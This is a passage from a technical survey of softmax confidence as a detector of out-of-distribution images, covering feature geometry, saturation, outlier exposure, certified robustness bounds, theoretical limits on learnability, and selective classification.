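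### Weak and unusual features

In *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021) wanted to explain why confidence detects unfamiliar images as well as it does, even though many researchers believed it had no way to. They argued that scaling an input is a misleading model of unfamiliar images, because pixel values are bounded and a digit with brighter pixels is arguably still a digit.

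Their explanation concerns the features in the network's last layer, a list of numbers **h** from which the network computes its logits. Each class has its own list of weights **w**<sub>*i*</sub>. Leaving aside a small constant, the logit for class *i* is

$$z_i = \|\mathbf{w}_i\|\,\|\mathbf{h}\|\cos\theta_i,$$

where θ<sub>*i*</sub> is the angle between the features and the weights of that class. The length of the features, ‖**h**‖, multiplies every logit, so halving it has the same effect on confidence as doubling the temperature. The angles show how closely the features match each class.

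Training teaches a network to respond to patterns that distinguish the known classes. An unfamiliar image usually either contains few of these patterns, which makes its feature vector short, or combines them in ways that match no class well. Suppose three classes have weight vectors of length 1 that point 120° apart, and the feature vectors lie in the same plane.

| Length of features | Angle to the nearest class | Confidence |
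|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0° | 0.9998 |
| 2 | 0° | 0.91 |
| 6 | 50° | 0.86 |
| 2 | 50° | 0.63 |

A larger angle reliably lowers confidence only if the class directions are evenly spread. Suppose the class directions are up, left and right. Features of length 1 that point exactly right get a confidence of 0.665. If the features turn slightly downwards, they match the "right" class less well, but the confidence rises to about 0.70 because they have moved even further from "up".

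Pearce and colleagues showed that evenly spread directions minimise the training loss under simplifying assumptions, and found roughly this arrangement in trained networks. To test whether the arrangement affects detection, they fixed the final weights of a small network in different arrangements and trained the rest to recognise three MNIST digits. They used Fashion-MNIST images as the OOD inputs.

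| Class directions | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Learned in training | 99.5% | 98.6% |
| Fixed, evenly spread | 99.6% | 98.9% |
| Fixed, three uneven arrangements | 99.2% to 99.5% | 69.5% to 73.6% |

Changing the class directions barely affected accuracy but lowered the AUROC by 25 points or more, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the drop. The task was very easy and the network was small, but the experiment is good evidence that the arrangement of the last layer affects detection, because the researchers set that arrangement directly.

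Another experiment tested whether networks respond mainly to familiar patterns. A network was trained on black-and-white digits, 9 pixels by 9, and then given about 134 million random images of that size. The images with the highest confidence were noisy but contained shapes resembling digits. In a separate experiment, deeper networks had a higher AUROC even after their accuracy had stopped improving.

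Hein and colleagues' results for unaltered images are consistent with this account. In every pair of datasets they tested, ordinary networks gave OOD images lower average confidence than ID images. But the size of this difference predicted detection performance poorly, as it did for the simulated detectors. With photographs of house numbers as the OOD data, the CIFAR-100 network had a larger mean gap than the CIFAR-10 network (0.18 versus 0.15) but a lower AUROC (71% versus 85%).

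### How much each cause contributes

Pearce and colleagues identified four reasons why detection with confidence can still fail:

- Saturation occurs when confidences are so close to 1 that the computer rounds them to exactly 1.
- Extrapolation occurs when an unfamiliar image's features differ from those of the training images but still produce high confidence.
- Some familiar images have low confidence because they resemble more than one class, so an unfamiliar image needs even lower confidence to stand out.
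- Feature overlap occurs when an unfamiliar image produces the same features as a familiar one.

To estimate the importance of each cause, they trained ResNet-18 networks on five datasets, using the other four as OOD data each time. They first measured the AUROC of entropy, which did slightly better than confidence. They then recalculated entropy at a temperature of 10 and attributed any improvement to saturation. Next they switched to a density score, which measures how common an image's features are among the training images. They attributed any improvement from this switch to extrapolation and ambiguous classes together, and any remaining shortfall to feature overlap.

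The last two columns of the table give the estimated losses in percentage points. SVHN is the dataset of house numbers.

| Training data | AUROC, confidence | AUROC, entropy | AUROC, density | Extrapolation and ambiguous classes | Feature overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 96.3% | 96.3% | 99.5% | 3.2 | 0.5 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 87.4% | 88.7% | 98.5% | 9.7 | 1.5 |
| SVHN | 90.7% | 90.9% | 93.2% | 2.3 | 6.8 |
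| CIFAR-10 | 85.4% | 85.7% | 89.3% | 3.6 | 10.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 78.6% | 80.6% | 82.5% | 2.0 | 17.5 |
| Average | 87.7% | 88.4% | 92.6% | 4.2 | 7.4 |

Saturation accounted for none of the AUROC shortfall on any of the five datasets. The published table contains two mistakes. It lists the feature overlap for CIFAR-10 as 0.7, but the correct figure is 10.7, since the density score's AUROC is 89.3% and the published average of 7.4 is correct only with 10.7. The caption also calls "cause 1" the main cause of failure, but that is the paper's label for saturation, whose measured contribution was zero.

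Pearce and colleagues conclude that feature overlap matters more than extrapolation. This is true on average, but for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, most of the loss came from extrapolation and ambiguous classes.

The average is also less certain than it looks, because any weakness in the density score counts as feature overlap. If just over 1.6 of the 7.4 points came from such weaknesses, extrapolation and ambiguous classes would be the larger cause. On the other hand, the researchers tuned the density score to improve its AUROC on OOD data, which may have made the overlap look smaller than it is.

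The density score can improve on confidence because it uses more of the features. ResNet-18 has 512 features in its last layer, but with ten classes, confidence depends on only nine combinations of them, the differences between the logits. If an unfamiliar image has ordinary values for those nine combinations but very unusual values for others, only the density score can detect it.

### Confidences that round to 1

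Saturation did not hurt detection in these ResNet-18 tests, but it can with other networks. In the 32-bit format that most networks use, a two-class softmax returns exactly 1 once the top logit leads by about 17. Inputs with leads of 20 and 40 have the same confidence, so a detector that uses confidence cannot rank them.

Suppose that half of ID inputs and a fifth of OOD inputs have a confidence of exactly 1. If we pair ID and OOD inputs at random, 10% of the pairs tie at a confidence of 1. AUROC counts each tie as half, so these pairs contribute 0.05 instead of the 0.10 they would contribute if the ID input always ranked higher. A detector that flags every input with confidence below 1 catches 80% of OOD inputs, and it can catch more only by flagging everything. FPR95 is unaffected here, because the cutoff that accepts 95% of ID inputs lies below 1.

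A developer who has kept the logits can easily separate the tied inputs by calculating one minus the confidence directly from them. With two classes, this is about 2 × 10<sup>−9</sup> for a lead of 20 and 4 × 10<sup>−18</sup> for a lead of 40, numbers that a computer can easily distinguish. Ranking by them gives the same order as unrounded confidence. Raising the temperature, as Pearce and colleagues did, also separates the tied inputs but may change the order of others.

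*Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein, 2020) proposes a stricter AUROC that gives no credit for ties between in-distribution and out-of-distribution inputs. A classifier that assigns every input the same confidence then scores 0% instead of 50%. None of the paper's reported results have enough ties to change the AUROC.

Confidences close to 1 can hide large differences in the logits even without rounding. *Softmax Is Not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (Akhavan Attar, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues, 2026) compares two CIFAR-100 images, one that the network classified correctly and one that it got badly wrong. Their confidences were 1.0 and 0.998, and their energy scores were 32.49 and 14.08. The energy scores are much further apart, but confidence and energy rank the two images in the same order. A confidence cutoff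 of 0.999 would also separate them, so the example isn't evidence that energy ranks images better.

### Feature overlap and pretrained networks

Feature overlap is harder to fix than saturation. If two images produce exactly the same features, any score computed from those features will be the same for both, including confidence at any temperature, the maximum logit, energy and the density score. A detector would need information from the pixels or an earlier layer to distinguish the images.

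Pearce and colleagues trained a network on three Fashion-MNIST classes, including ankle boots. The network consistently mapped MNIST digits to the features of an ankle boot and classified them as boots with high confidence. It had only learned what distinguishes boots from the other two kinds of clothing.

A network pretrained on a large and varied set of images may learn features that separate more kinds of objects. Pearce and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning an EfficientNetB1 pretrained on ImageNet on each of five smaller datasets, which covered satellite images, cancer tissue, pets, flowers and bean leaves. The average AUROC was 99.0% for confidence, 99.5% for entropy and 100.0% for the density score. They attributed 0.3 points of entropy's 0.5-point shortfall to saturation, 0.2 to extrapolation and ambiguous classes, and none to feature overlap.

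These results do not show how much the pretraining helped, because the datasets changed along with the network. Telling pets from satellite images is probably easier than telling CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100. Yang, Kar and colleagues also got poor results with a fine-tuned DINOv2, so pretraining does not guarantee that confidence will work well after fine-tuning.

*On the Importance of Embedding Norms in Self-Supervised Learning* (2025) supports the part of the explanation that involves feature length. In networks trained on CIFAR-10 images without labels, new CIFAR-10 images had slightly shorter features than the training images, and CIFAR-100 images had much shorter ones. Swapping the two datasets gave the same pattern.

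Results for large pretrained vision models are less consistent. Detectors based on feature length assume that familiar images have longer features. *Mahalanobis++* (2025) reports feature lengths that violate this assumption and suggests that such detectors may need specially trained networks. Short features can also cause errors in detectors that measure the distance to the average features of each class. In one experiment, shrinking the features of OOD images to about half their length made a detector of this kind accept all of them, even though the same change would have lowered the classifier's confidence in them.

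*Are You Thinking What I am Thinking?* (2026) tested ImageNet models on microscope images and rangoli (South Asian floral and geometric patterns), neither of which is an ImageNet class. Images of the same unfamiliar kind produced less consistent activations than images of a known class, and the models assigned them to many unrelated classes. This fits the idea that unfamiliar images have unusual combinations of features. But a wide spread of predicted classes does not imply low confidence, because each wrong prediction could still have high confidence.

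*Noise reduction in BERT NER models for clinical entity extraction* (2026) uses the same list of causes to explain why softmax confidence can be unreliable when a language model extracts medical terms from text. However, Pearce and colleagues measured the causes only in image networks, so their percentages may not apply to text.

### Deliberately altered inputs

All of these explanations concern images that nobody chose for their effect on the network. A histogram shows how often each confidence occurs among such images, but someone who wants a classifier to accept an unfamiliar image can search for a version that gets high confidence. If one in a million slightly altered versions of an image got high confidence, a random sample of 10,000 versions would have only a 1% chance of containing one. The histogram would probably look safe, even though the person searching needs to find only one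 such version.

Hein and colleagues tested a network trained on house numbers, and its confidence separated ID images from smoothed noise with an AUROC of 94.3%. After they altered the noise to increase the network's confidence, the AUROC fell to 0.4%, so almost every noise image had higher confidence than almost every house number. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) also found that confidence was worse than chance at separating ordinary images from deliberately altered ones.

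Bitterwolf and colleagues calculate an upper bound on the confidence of every image that differs from a given one by no more than a fixed amount per pixel. Testing more altered images cannot establish such a bound, because an untested one might get higher confidence. They start with the lowest and highest values each pixel could take, use these to bound each number in the next layer, and continue layer by layer up to the differences between logits.

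For example, suppose there are two classes and the first class's logit exceeds the second's by 2*x* − *y*, where *x* is between 0.4 and 0.6 and *y* is between 0.1 and 0.3. The difference is then between 0.5 and 1.1, so the confidence cannot exceed 1/(1 + e<sup>−1.1</sup>) ≈ 0.75. In a deep network, the ranges widen from layer to layer, and the calculated bound can be much higher than any confidence the network actually gives.

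For this reason, Bitterwolf and colleagues also trained networks to have low upper bounds on confidence around a large set of OOD images. In one example, a CIFAR-10 classifier receives a picture of a chimpanzee, which is not one of its ten classes. They could guarantee that changing the pixel values by up to 1% of their range would not raise the classifier's confidence above 22.7%.

The table compares three ways of training a CIFAR-10 classifier, with CIFAR-100 as the OOD data. Outlier exposure trains the network to give low confidence to a set of OOD images but does not account for altered versions of them. The last method also lowers the upper bounds on confidence for the 80% of those images where this is easiest. The guaranteed AUROC uses each OOD image's upper bound in place of its confidence.

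| Training method | Accuracy | Mean ID confidence | Mean OOD confidence | Mean OOD upper bound | AUROC | Guaranteed AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90.1% | 95.1% | 79.0% | 100.0% | 84.3% | 0.0% |
| Outlier exposure | 90.7% | 85.1% | 31.6% | 100.0% | 92.4% | 0.0% |
| Outlier exposure with bounds | 90.1% | 64.1% | 23.1% | 64.4% | 85.6% | 42.3% |

The guarantee reduces accuracy only slightly, but it lowers confidence on familiar images and makes detection of unaltered OOD images worse than with outlier exposure alone. Lowering the bounds for all OOD training images, instead of 80%, raised the guaranteed AUROC to 54.2% but reduced the ordinary AUROC to 70.0%. A guaranteed AUROC of 0% means only that the method could not prove any separation, not that every alteration would succeed.

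The table has another example of a misleading mean gap. Training with bounds gave a gap of 41 percentage points, compared with 16 for ordinary training, but its AUROC was only 1.3 points higher.

The gap between the AUROC and the guaranteed AUROC depends on the data. For a network trained on house numbers, with CIFAR-10 as the OOD data, the AUROC was 99.7% and the guaranteed AUROC was 98.1%. For a digit classifier tested on handwritten letters, the AUROC was 99.0% but the guaranteed AUROC was only 3.3%, partly because the permitted changes were much larger, at 30% of the pixel range. Each guarantee applies only to changes up to the chosen size, and only around images for which the bound has been calculated.

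## Diagnostic experiments: doubt about the label and unfamiliar inputs

Confidence depends on how clearly one known class beats the others, while OOD detection is about whether the input comes from the training source. Confidence can therefore be low for a familiar input that is hard to label, and high for an unfamiliar input that is easy to mistake for one particular class.

Suppose a classifier has learned to tell cats from dogs. A photograph of a dog curled up with its face hidden might get a logit of 1.2 for "dog" and 1.0 for "cat", which gives a confidence of 0.55. A photograph of an aeroplane might share some features that distinguish dogs from cats. If it gets a logit of 4 for "dog" and 0 for "cat", the classifier's confidence is 0.98, so any confidence cutoff that accepts the dog also accepts the aeroplane.

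Li and colleagues use the aeroplane example to argue that confidence mixes label uncertainty (doubt about which known class is right) with doubt about where the input came from. They also demonstrated this by training a small network on the cars and trucks in CIFAR-10 and then giving it dogs. It classified many of the dogs as trucks, with almost the same spread of confidences as for real trucks, so no confidence cutoff could separate the dogs from the trucks.

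### What ordinary training teaches

More training data from the same source would not solve this problem. The classifier with the lowest possible training loss outputs *p*(*k* | *x*, in), the probability that image *x* belongs to class *k*, given that the image is ID. If cats and dogs are equally common, Bayes' rule gives

$$p(\text{dog} \mid x, \text{in}) = \frac{p(x \mid \text{dog})}{p(x \mid \text{dog}) + p(x \mid \text{cat})}.$$

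An image that is nine times as probable among dogs as among cats gets a confidence of 0.9. Another image could be a million times rarer in both classes and still get 0.9, because the factor of a million cancels. The ideal output therefore contains no information about how common the image is in the training source.

For an aeroplane, both probabilities on the right are zero, so the ratio is undefined. The training loss does not directly constrain the output for such an input, so the confidence depends on how the network extrapolates from cats and dogs.

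### Same confidence, opposite reasons

Developers can add the missing information by training on outliers, which are stand-in OOD images. *Outlier Exposure with Confidence Control for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Papadopoulos, Rajati and colleagues, 2019) describes how the method developed. Early versions trained the classifier to give every class the same probability on artificial images from a second network. Outlier exposure replaced these with a large, varied set of real images. Papadopoulos and colleagues changed the loss to pull every class probability towards 1/*K*, because they had found that pushing down only the largest probability could raise another above it.

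Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022), in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, worked out what confidence means for a classifier that learns this task perfectly. Let *p*(in | *x*) be the probability that image *x* is ID, when it comes from the mixture of ID images and outliers used in training. The classifier should predict the class label if the image is ID and give each class 1/*K* if it is an outlier. Averaging these two targets gives, for class *k*,

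$$s_k = p(\text{in} \mid x)\,p(k \mid x, \text{in}) + \frac{1 - p(\text{in} \mid x)}{K}.$$

If the classifier outputs probabilities *q<sub>k</sub>*, its expected loss on this image is proportional to −Σ *s<sub>k</sub>* log *q<sub>k</sub>*. This is smallest when every *q<sub>k</sub>* equals *s<sub>k</sub>*, so the confidence is the largest *s<sub>k</sub>*. Rearranging gives

$$\text{confidence} = p(\text{in} \mid x)\left[\max_k p(k \mid x, \text{in}) - \frac{1}{K}\right] + \frac{1}{K}.$$

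Ordinary training has no outliers, so *p*(in | *x*) is 1 for every training image. The formula then reduces to the largest class probability, without the factor that could have lowered the confidence for the aeroplane.

Even with that factor, a single number combines doubt about the label with doubt about whether the input is ID. With ten classes, an image that is certainly ID but has only a 55% chance of showing a dog gets 1 × (0.55 − 0.1) + 0.1 = 0.55. An image that has a 50% chance of being an outlier, but would certainly show a dog if it were ID, also gets 0.5 × (1 − 0.1) + 0.1 = 0.55.

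Bitterwolf and colleagues give a more extreme example, a classifier that identifies the country that issued a one-euro coin. A photograph of the side that is the same in every country gets a confidence of 1/*K*. If the outliers are poker chips, they also get 1/*K*. The classifier could distinguish the coins from the chips if it had an extra output class for outliers, because one minus the probability of that class is *p*(in | *x*).

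| Input (ten known classes) | Probability of being ID | Largest class probability if ID | Confidence after outlier training | One minus the extra-class probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous dog | 1 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 1 |
| Possible outlier | 0.5 | 1 | 0.55 | 0.5 |
| Common side of a coin | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Poker chip | 0 | any | 0.1 | 0 |

In theory, the extra class is the better choice if the OOD inputs in use resemble the training outliers. Bitterwolf and colleagues tested both methods on networks trained with almost nine million outlier photographs from OpenImages, a varied collection. The table shows FPR95 for some of the OOD datasets, none of which they used in training.

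| Training data | OOD data | Ordinary confidence | Confidence after outlier training | Extra class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | celebrity faces | 76.0% | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | house numbers | 47.9% | 9.6% | 2.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 60.4% | 54.1% | 72.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | house numbers | 75.5% | 47.4% | 11.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 80.6% | 84.6% | 93.9% |

Outlier training almost solved the problem of faces but did little for the near OOD pairs, and made one slightly worse. The extra class was the best score for house numbers but the worst for both near OOD pairs, where even ordinary confidence did better. Label uncertainty must therefore contain some information about near OOD images that the extra class did not capture. Using the same network's largest known-class probability as the score, which combines both kinds of doubt, reduced the extra class's 72.0% to 55.2%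 and its 93.9% to 84.5%.

### Ambiguous photographs and striped textures

Li and colleagues looked for both kinds of error in networks trained on ImageNet. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, such as a desk with a keyboard and a mouse, but the dataset gives each photograph only one label. They used annotations from an earlier relabelling project to select the photographs for which people had found more than one valid label.

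Li and colleagues tested five networks, ranging from ResNet-18 to the largest DINOv2 model. On average, the networks were less certain about photographs with several valid labels than about other ImageNet images. When they compared these photographs with ImageNet-OOD, the near OOD dataset from their larger test of 14 models, the AUROC was only about 0.6, so confidence does little to distinguish photographs with several valid labels from unfamiliar ones.

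This result comes from a subset that Li and colleagues chose for its doubtful labels, so it does not show how much such photographs reduce the overall AUROC. That depends on how common they are, because the overall AUROC is an average over ID images. Suppose they make up 20% of the ID data and have an AUROC of 0.60, while the rest have 0.85. The overall AUROC is then 0.2 × 0.60 + 0.8 × 0.85 = 0.80. Removing them would raise it to 0.85, which closes only a quarter of the gap to a perfect score of 1.

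The opposite error appeared with the "striped" category of Textures. The networks gave striped patterns about the same confidence as ImageNet photographs, and four scores (confidence, maximum logit, energy and entropy) all did about as well as guessing at telling the two apart. Perhaps stripes resemble a feature that the networks use to recognise some known classes, such as zebras.

Striped patterns are a particularly bad case, since confidence does better than chance on Textures as a whole. Some of the striped images may also show a known object, as other Textures images do. The test is still a useful warning that an average over a whole dataset can hide a category the detector misses almost completely, and a deployed system might receive mostly images of that category.

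### How much the features could reveal

Li and colleagues next asked whether the networks' internal features contain enough information to separate ID from OOD images. They trained a linear classifier on features from both groups and tested it on new images from the same two sources. They call this classifier an oracle because a real detector would not have examples of the OOD source in advance.

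Even with features from the largest DINOv2 model, the oracle had an error of more than 5% on ImageNet-OOD. "Error" here means one minus the AUROC, so if we pair each ID image with each OOD image, the oracle ranks more than 5% of the pairs in the wrong order. This is different from misclassifying 5% of images at a particular cutoff.

Li and colleagues call this error irreducible and write that no method based on the features could avoid it. A linear classifier cannot establish that, because it scores each image with a weighted sum of the features and can miss differences that a more flexible detector would find. If the features of ID images form a small ring and those of OOD images form a larger ring around the same centre, every weighted sum has an AUROC of 0.5, even though distance from the centre separates the two groups perfectly. The oracle's error therefore estimates a linear detector's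 error, and the minimum for these features may be lower.

The oracle also shows how much information the usual scores do not use. An AUROC just below 0.95 would be excellent for near OOD detection. In Lee and Kang's tests, which used other near OOD datasets and mostly smaller networks, the confidence score had an average AUROC of 0.772. Li and colleagues found that the best of six standard scores was consistently worse than the oracle.

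Much of that difference seems to come from not knowing which features to use. Li and colleagues restricted a feature-distance score to the combinations of features that worked best for a given OOD dataset, which raised the score's AUROC by more than 10 points on average. With one network, however, the 32 combinations that best detected ImageNet-OOD made detection of Textures and iNaturalist worse. A developer who does not know what the OOD inputs will look like cannot reliably select the right combinations.

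Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, found a similar difference with other data. Across 19 combinations of networks and datasets, a linear classifier trained with OOD labels had an AUROC between 0.87 and 1.00, and no detector fitted only to ID data matched it. In one test with newsgroup posts about Mac hardware, the classifier scored 0.88 and the other detectors scored between 0.51 and 0.60. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* also reports that detectors trained on labelled OOD data tend to do better, but that the data must be complete and relevant.

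### Outliers, ensembles and larger models

Li and colleagues tested several common remedies. To test outlier training, they trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and used other classes from Tiny ImageNet as outliers. Detection improved for most datasets with new classes, but not for MNIST digits, which look very different from the outliers.

Outlier training also reduced the classifier's accuracy on changed images of known classes. Accuracy fell by more than 10% across tests that included blurred and noisy CIFAR-10 images and photographs of the same classes from other collections. A network trained to be uncertain about many unusual images may also become uncertain about unusual pictures of known classes, such as dogs. Li and colleagues found that accuracy also fell on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, but Bitterwolf and colleagues found almost no change, with 95.2% accuracy without outliers and 95.1%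 with them. The drop in accuracy may therefore depend on the outliers and the training settings.

Adding an extra class had similar limits. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. The network detected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, as out-of-distribution, but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

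Another remedy uses epistemic uncertainty, which is doubt about the network itself. A developer can train an ensemble of networks on the same data and average their outputs. If half of the networks give an image of an aeroplane a 0.99 probability of being a dog and the other half give it a 0.99 probability of being a cat, the average confidence is only 0.5. An ambiguous image of a dog would also get about 0.5, but the networks would agree about it, so the developer can tell the two images apart by measuring how much the networks disagree.

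Li and colleagues object that this disagreement should disappear as the training data grows, although OOD inputs would still exist. To test this, they trained a final layer on ResNet-18 features to classify aeroplanes, dogs and trucks, and represented the remaining doubt about its weights with a bell curve. As they added training images, the bell curve narrowed and detection got worse, until it was about as good as with a single ordinary layer.

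The experiment concerns only the last layer, so it is weak evidence about ensembles of whole networks. The argument also assumes that enough ID data would determine every weight that matters. Suppose one feature is always zero for cats and dogs but large for aeroplanes. No amount of cat and dog data would determine its weight, so the networks in an ensemble could still disagree about aeroplanes. Experiments would have to show whether real networks have many such features.

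Larger models and more varied training data helped, but slowly. On ImageNet-OOD, the oracle's error fell gradually across 12 models of increasing size. In a separate comparison of 54 models, those with higher ImageNet accuracy generally had a higher AUROC for confidence. Above about 75% accuracy, however, the results depended more on the pretraining data.

The biggest jump came from models pretrained on ImageNet-21K, a larger collection with about 21,000 classes. ImageNet-OOD consists of images from that collection, so these models had already seen its supposedly unfamiliar classes. Their high scores show that seeing the test classes during pretraining helps, but are weak evidence of how the models would handle new classes.

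### Does the mismatch make confidence a bad detector?

Li and colleagues conclude that using a classifier trained only on ID data for OOD detection is "fundamentally flawed". They do show that ordinary training guarantees nothing about unfamiliar inputs. But OOD detection requires only a score that is usually higher for ID images than for OOD images, and such a score doesn't have to estimate the probability that an image is ID.

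Confidence often meets that weaker condition, as the benchmark results for scene photographs and iNaturalist showed. Pearce and colleagues attributed this to the weak or unusual features of many unfamiliar images. If confidence works through this kind of association, its performance should vary widely between OOD sources, as it does in the benchmarks. The mismatch means that a result on one source may not hold for another, but it gives little reason to expect confidence to fail on every source.

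Flagging doubtful labels can also be useful. If the classifier's probabilities are accurate, its answer for the curled-up dog has a 45% chance of being wrong. An OOD benchmark counts a flag on this image as a false alarm, but a user who wants to avoid wrong answers would want someone to check the image.

*When Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026) examines this overlap in classifiers trained with some wrong labels. In its pooled results, 93.2% of the mistakes on ID images had low confidence, and their scores overlapped with those of OOD images. Correctly classified ID images were much easier to separate from OOD images. Many of the ID images that a confidence detector confuses with OOD images are therefore ones that the classifier also misclassifies.

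After a system flags an input, the right response depends on whether the label is in doubt or the input is unfamiliar. If the input is an ambiguous image of a dog, a person can label it correctly and leave the classifier unchanged. If the system keeps receiving images of aeroplanes, either the classifier needs a new class or someone needs to find out why the camera is sending them. An operator cannot tell from confidence alone which of these has happened.

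Later papers have mostly accepted the argument or narrowed it. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) cites it for the weaker claim that a classifier's learned features are not always the best for detection. Balachandran calls the critique complementary to the finding that some apparent failures come from mistakes in the benchmark.

In Balachandran's example, a detector for scanned documents had an AUROC of 0.326, far worse than guessing. The supposedly OOD documents were memos, but the network's training data and the detector's ID reference data both included memos. After Balachandran removed memos from both and retrained the network, the AUROC rose to 0.911. A check of 24 standard pairs of datasets found no sign that the way they were built causes this mistake. The reply gives a reason to check a benchmark before blaming the method, but it does not explain the results on ambiguous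 photographs or striped textures.

### Why no score detects every OOD source

Li and colleagues recommend methods that estimate the probability that an input came from a different distribution. That probability depends on what the other distribution is, and no score works for all such distributions.

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) prove in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* that for any score of a single input, some OOD source gives exactly the same distribution of scores as the ID data. Suppose the ID source produces images A, B, C and D equally often, with a confidence of 0.9 for A and B and 0.6 for C and D. Another source produces only A and C, each half of the time. Both sources then give 0.9 half of the time and 0.6 half of the time, so every rule based on confidence has a detection rate equal to its false alarm rate.

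The proof assumes that different inputs can share a score, and it holds even if the developer knows the ID distribution exactly. But the OOD source in the example produces only familiar images, in unusual proportions, and few users would want to flag them individually. The theorem shows that a developer has to specify which OOD sources matter, but it does not rule out telling aeroplanes from dogs.

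For confidence, the same construction can work with unfamiliar images. If unfamiliar images also receive every confidence that ID images receive, a source containing them in the right proportions would reproduce the ID histogram. The dog images that Li and colleagues' network classified as trucks come close to reproducing it for one class.

Errors are unavoidable when both sources can produce the same inputs. Zhang and colleagues consider such overlap unlikely for common test pairs because, for example, we would not expect to find a house number in CIFAR-10. They attribute many failures to models that estimate the ID distribution badly.

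Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, studied what an algorithm can learn from ID examples alone. An extended version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024), defines learnability and states the conditions. The algorithm chooses from a fixed set of candidate classifiers. Detection is learnable if the expected error approaches the lowest that any candidate can achieve as the number of training examples grows. One algorithm must do this for every pair of ID and OOD sources under consideration, with the same guaranteed rate of improvement for all.

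If every possible pair is allowed, detection is not learnable when the candidate rules divide inputs into accepted and flagged in at least two different ways. The rising pair of histograms from the theory section shows one reason. The algorithm has no information about how common OOD inputs will be, so its rule must be close to the best at any prevalence. If the candidates include "accept everything" and "flag everything", that one rule must have almost no false alarms, in case OOD inputs are very rare, and almost no misses, in case they are very common. For the rising pair, the false alarm rate and the miss rate always add up to at least 0.57, so no rule can achieve both.

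Ruling out overlap is not enough. Fang and colleagues prove that detection is still not learnable under three conditions:

- For every input, at least one candidate flags it.
- The candidates have a finite VC dimension, a measure of how flexibly they can divide up the inputs.
- There is no limit on how many different inputs a candidate can accept.

You cannot tell from a sample of ID images which unseen images are rare ID images and which are OOD, and candidate detectors with limited flexibility cannot fit every possible boundary between the two. Fang and colleagues prove a similar result for AUROC, which does not depend on a cutoff, so choosing a better cutoff would not be enough to solve the problem.

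For fully connected networks, they show that detection without overlap is learnable if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images technically meet this condition, but a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 numbers with 256 possible values each, which allows about 10<sup>7398</sup> different images. We can conclude little about training on 50,000 images from a guarantee that holds only as the training set grows without limit.

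*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* relaxes the definition in two ways. The algorithm is given the proportion of inputs that will be OOD, and the number of examples it needs may depend on the particular ID source. The table shows which assumptions then make detection learnable. In every row, the ID and OOD sources never produce the same input.

| Further assumption | Learnable? |
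|---|---|
| None | No |
| Every OOD input is at least a fixed distance from every ID input | Yes |
| All ID sources, or all OOD sources, have smoothly varying densities | Yes |
| ID inputs fill a region without holes or dents, in two or more dimensions | No |
| As above, and ID inputs have a probability density over that region | Yes |

The paper suggests that detectors may work in practice because real data and benchmarks have favourable properties of this kind. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* likewise notes that the impossibility theorems apply when the possible distributions are unrestricted. A developer can restrict them, for example by assuming that OOD images will differ clearly from every training image. But ID data alone cannot confirm that assumption, because the assumption also concerns future inputs.

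## Tests in use: rejecting predictions, asking for help and estimating accuracy

Benchmarks usually contain thousands of OOD inputs, but a deployed system may receive very few. Suppose that one input in 1,000 is OOD, and that a cutoff flags 40% of OOD inputs and 5% of ID inputs. Out of a million inputs, the results are:

| | Flagged | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| OOD inputs | 400 | 600 |
| ID inputs | 49,950 | 949,050 |

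Only 400 of the 50,350 alarms are correct, which is 0.8%. If a person needs ten seconds to check each alarm, checking them all takes about 140 hours, or 21 minutes for every OOD input found. Even if the cutoff detected all 1,000 OOD inputs, only 2% of the alarms would be correct.

The false alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to 0.04% for half of the alarms to be right at the same detection rate. FPR95 describes a cutoff with 5% false alarms, so it gives little idea of how a detector performs at 0.04%. Most test sets are also too small to measure such a low rate. OpenOOD uses 9,000 ID test images for CIFAR-10, and 0.04% of them is about four images.

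Some false alarms are useful, however, because the classifier would have given the flagged ID input a wrong label.

### Refusing wrong answers as well as unfamiliar inputs

A selective classifier refuses to answer when its score is below a cutoff. *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data* (Xia and Bouganis, 2022) studies selective classifiers that receive a mixture of ID and OOD inputs. The classifier should answer only for the ID inputs that it classifies correctly.

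Xia and Bouganis trained ResNet-50 networks on 200 ImageNet classes and tested them with nine OOD datasets. The networks misclassified 19% of ID images. The table shows what the system wrongly accepts with each score when it accepts 95% of the correctly classified ID images. ViM combines the energy score with a measure of unusual features, and SIRC is Xia and Bouganis's method.

| Score | Misclassified ID images accepted | OOD images accepted |
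|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 52.1% | 43.3% |
| Energy | 69.8% | 35.3% |
| ViM | 78.1% | 38.1% |
| SIRC, with entropy and a feature score | 54.0% | 30.1% |

Energy and ViM accept fewer OOD images than confidence does, but many more misclassified images. If 1% of 10,000 inputs are OOD, confidence accepts 981 misclassified images and 43 OOD images, while energy accepts 1,313 misclassified images and 35 OOD images. If both kinds of mistake count equally, energy is better only when more than about 30% of inputs are OOD. Xia and Bouganis pooled their OOD datasets and varied the share of OOD inputs and the weight given to each kind of mistake. In most of the settings they tried, energy and ViM were often worse than confidence.

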